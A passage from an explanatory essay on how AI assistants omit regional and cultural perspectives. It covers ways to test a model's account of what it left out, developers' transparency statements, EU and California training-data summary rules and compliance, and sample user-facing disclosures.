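That reason is believable for withholding a list of archives that a company tracked down or licensed. It's much less convincing for withholding a statement that about 1% of the text came from Pakistan, which wouldn't help a rival find any of it. Keeping the corpus secret also doesn't justify hiding how the finished assistant behaves. The 31% comes from reading replies, so the money-transfer company could publish it without revealing any training documents.

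The system can't supply the missing information automatically either. Decoding normally produces no list of the views the model could have expressed but didn't, and such a list would still omit any view the model never learned.

A fluent answer looks the same whether or not it leaves something out, so users can't easily tell when something is missing. Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in perfect Indonesian but advised him to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. The friend noticed that this advice didn't fit Indonesian family life, but Barkin, an anthropologist, suspects that many users wouldn't notice such a mismatch.

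He compares this with Bollywood films in the Nigerian city of Kano, where Muslim viewers reinterpret the stories to fit their own values. They can do this partly because they know the films are foreign. A chatbot's advice comes in the user's own language, with no label giving its country of origin. The comparison seems fair, although it also suggests the simple remedy of adding that label.

Companies do publish some information, but in documents that few users will open and even specialists have trouble finding. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the training-data summaries that European law requires, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* calls finding them its largest challenge. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Recommendations* (2026), written by researchers at the lab and a colleague at Mozilla, asks developers to mention each summary on the model's other web pages.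 That would help journalists and business customers more than someone asking the model a personal question.

### Asking a model what it left out

A user could ask, "What did you leave out?" The model can't consult a record of the alternatives it discarded, so it writes a new answer from the conversation and what it learned in training. The question can still be useful, because it may bring out a perspective the first answer omitted.

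The Indonesian word *malu* is often translated as "shame", but anthropologists describe it as closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people. In Barkin's experiments, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini included this social meaning when asked to define the word. When he used it in a scenario without asking what it meant, all three treated it as a private emotion, and one reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence. He doesn't give counts, so it's unclear how consistent the pattern is, but the models could evidently provide the social meaning when asked for a definition.

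A user who doesn't know anything is missing can't ask such a specific question. The general question may bring out less of what is missing, and some of the answer may be wrong, as many of the extra names Kirsten and colleagues collected were.

A tester can measure how well an assistant identifies its own omissions. Suppose a panel of people in Lahore lists six views on caring for ageing parents, and the assistant's answer includes two of them. When asked what it left out, the assistant names five views. Three are among the missing views, one was already in the answer, and one is a custom that nobody on the panel recognises. The assistant has found three of the four missing views, or 75%, but only three of its five suggestions, or 60%, are real omissions.

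As a control, the tester also asks the same question about an answer that the panel considers complete, and about the answer to whether 17 is prime. If the assistant lists just as many omissions for these answers, it is listing them because it was asked to, and the length of the list does not measure how much is missing.

An assistant's explanation for an omission deserves more suspicion than its list of missing views. Suppose the assistant replies, "My training data are mostly American." That may well be true, but a model can't count the documents it learned from. Its training text probably includes many articles that make the same point about language models, so it could give this explanation even if the real cause was, say, a two-sentence limit or a bad search result.

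Some of a model's claims are accurate, as Claude 4 Sonnet's figures for US states were, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues could confirm those figures only by comparing them with an open corpus. A model's claims about its own assumptions are easier to check. If an assistant says it assumed that the user was American, a tester can repeat the original question with "I live in the United States" and then with "I live in Lahore". The claim is plausible if only the Lahore answer differs from the original.

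Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning may mention the eldest son even though the final answer doesn't. That is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it shows that the model included the view in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention him, the tester learns much less, since the model might still describe him well if asked.

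### What developers say about their own systems

OpenAI is unusually direct on one help page, *Is ChatGPT biased?*, which is written partly for teachers. The page says the model is "skewed towards Western views and performs best in English" and that the company has tested some of its safeguards only in English. It also warns that ChatGPT may unfairly judge the work of students who are learning English.

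This is far more useful than saying nothing, but too vague to act on. The page doesn't identify the model it describes, the subjects affected or the size of the skew. The word "Western" also doesn't convey the lean towards Japan or the reluctance to criticise authoritarian rulers.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT should be objective by default on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, and should help users explore several perspectives. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour, has a principle on the same theme called "Seeking the Truth Together". OpenAI can sincerely hold this aim while admitting that ChatGPT falls short of it, but someone who reads only the aim will probably expect broader answers than ChatGPT gives.

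Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, says the models were trained on public web pages, private data from other companies, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and material that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic's *Model training notice* calls the online material "broad and varied" and says the company's crawler doesn't enter password-protected pages. These passages could reassure someone worried about privacy, but they don't show whether "broad" includes Pakistan or where the paid contractors live.

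Such descriptions are typical of the industry. Large companies ranked in the middle of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 out of 100, and shared nothing about their training data.

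Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for transparency about data, labour and other resources as companies selling to consumers or to both. There were only four such companies, and IBM's full marks raised their average. Still, business customers often demand documentation before they sign a contract, which individual users can't do. An organisation deploying a model may therefore get regional figures from a supplier that has never published any.

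### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither requires an assistant to tell users which perspectives an answer leaves out.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data on their websites since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022. Popular AI outlines the 12 topics that the law lists for these summaries.

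| | EU form | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | A description "where applicable", with a focus on EU languages | Not among the 12 topics |
| Countries and regions | A description if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable; also part of the description of crawled text | Not among the 12 topics |
| Amount of text | One of three very broad ranges | Number of data points, with ranges and estimates allowed |
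| People who rated or labelled data | A general description of the data | Not among the 12 topics |
| Web search during use | Voluntary | Not among the 12 topics |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; the state would probably use its law on unfair competition |

The Commission had cultural omissions in mind when it wrote the form. Its notice says that information about the training text can help companies that build on a model assess how diverse the text is and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. But developers can answer the questions about regions with little detail. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and the form's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference.

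The list of websites may be the most useful part of the form for tracing an omission. A developer that crawls the web must name the 10% of domains from which it took the most content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Anyone can count how many of the listed domains end in .pk, .hn or .de. The count would miss local sites with .com addresses, and developers don't have to report how much text came from each site. The list also excludes ready-made collections such as Common Crawl's, which developers report separately.

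#### How well developers comply in Europe

The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces it, couldn't impose penalties until a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026 after an exhaustive search, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 when enforcement began, and the lab had found 80 by December. The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

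Enforcement therefore seems to have produced many more documents, but not very informative ones. The lab gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, got B+ and A+. The grades combine up to 242 checks, many of them about copyright or ease of access, so a high grade doesn't mean that a summary covers regions well.

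The summaries differ in how much detail they give in the language field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as multilingual, while the summary for Apertus 1.5, by the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), gives a figure of more than 1,000 languages. Readers can still learn little about balance from that figure, because 1,000 of those languages could together make up 1% of the text.

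The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A company that can't find out which languages its supplier trained on can now take the problem to the AI Office.

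Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer to a duty about regions. It requires the data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take account of the geographical setting where people will use the systems. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Even then, the rules wouldn't apply to most everyday questions about family.

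#### The dispute over California's law

xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, and that they help people compare systems and work out where biases come from. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, so developers still have to comply.

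Even if California wins completely, the law will do little to help people find regional omissions, since a developer can cover all 12 topics without naming a language or a country. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face. The case matters more for its possible effect on future laws, because one that asks for shares of training data by language or country would be much harder to defend if the courts accept xAI's broader arguments.

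### Whether people notice, and whether notices help

Barkin's friend shows that a user can notice a foreign assumption, but he is one person and was asking about his own society. Someone in Leeds reading the same advice has no reason to find it odd. Direct evidence on how often people notice a missing regional view is scarce, and so is evidence on whether telling them about it changes what they do.

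A notice could make people check answers less because it makes the assistant seem careful. The assistant's questions reduced checking in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A notice could also make people doubt answers that have nothing wrong with them.

A company can run a fairly small trial to test how these notices affect users. It recruits 600 people, 300 from Lahore and 300 from Leeds, and shows them an answer that recommends an open conversation and a look at local care homes. In each group, a third see no notice, a third see "AI answers may not reflect every culture", and a third see a notice that names the country the answer assumes. Participants can then ask the assistant more questions before writing down what they would advise a friend to do.

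The researchers count how many people ask about other views, how many can name one that was missing, and how many change their advice. With 200 people per notice, the trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who ask about other views. That calculation combines the two cities, so the company would need more people to compare Lahore with Leeds.

Everyone should also see a second answer that reviewers from both cities consider complete, with the same kind of notice or none. If the notice lowers trust in both answers equally, it has made people more suspicious without helping them find the gap. Trial participants probably read more carefully than people in a hurry, so the company should check the results against what real customers do.

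### Two sample disclosures

A disclosure in the model's documentation can include numbers and describe how the company got them. It is mainly for business customers, journalists and outside testers. Here is one for the money-transfer company's finished assistant, with invented results from its new test questions:

> In November 2026 we asked this assistant 40 open questions about family and money, five times each, in English, for customers in Lahore. In 34% of the replies, it gave none of the relevant views that our 12 Pakistani reviewers had listed. In 8%, it presented one view as the only Pakistani one. All the reviewers live in cities, so the list may lack rural views. We have not tested the assistant in Urdu or Punjabi, or for any country except Pakistan and Britain. Our model's supplier does not publish how much of its training text comes from Pakistan. We will repeat the test when the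 model changes.

The sentences about what the company hasn't tested are probably the most valuable. Without them, a bank in Karachi might assume that the results also cover customers who write in Urdu. The statement's main weakness is that the company chose the questions and the reviewers, so it should publish both. The figures will go out of date as soon as the supplier updates the model, which is why the statement names a month.

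A customer in the middle of a conversation needs something much shorter. Suppose she asks who should look after an ageing parent, and the assistant gives a two-sentence answer about talking openly and comparing care homes. It could add:

> This assumes that your parent lives in Britain and that paid care is an option. Many families expect the children to provide care themselves, and some expect it of the eldest son. You can name a country or custom for more detail.

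This notice states an assumption, which the user can compare with her own situation. A list of omissions would be harder to trust, because nobody can complete it and because naming one missing view can suggest that the answer includes all the others. A general warning such as "AI answers may not reflect every culture" avoids that problem but is true of every answer, so it doesn't help her decide whether to rely on this one.

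The company has to check that the label is right. If the assistant writes "for Pakistan" above the American tax deadline, the label makes the error more believable. A tester can collect a few hundred labelled answers and check whether the facts in each are true of the country on its label.

Notices also add clutter. A company could limit them to questions whose answers vary by place, but no system will identify those perfectly. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers have a serious regional gap, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900. Only 47% of the 170 notices are then on answers with a serious gap, and users may learn to ignore them all. The other 20 answers with a gap carry no notice, so users who have come to rely on notices may assume that nothing is missing.

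The balance depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The country is worth naming in every answer about tax, medicine or emergency numbers, because "in the United States" adds only four words and a wrong assumption could do serious harm. For a recipe, the notice would usually be a nuisance. On family questions, the company should first check whether the answer has room for the missing view. The sample notice already mentions the eldest son, so a slightly longer answer could describe his role properly and would then need only a few words about the country it assumes.
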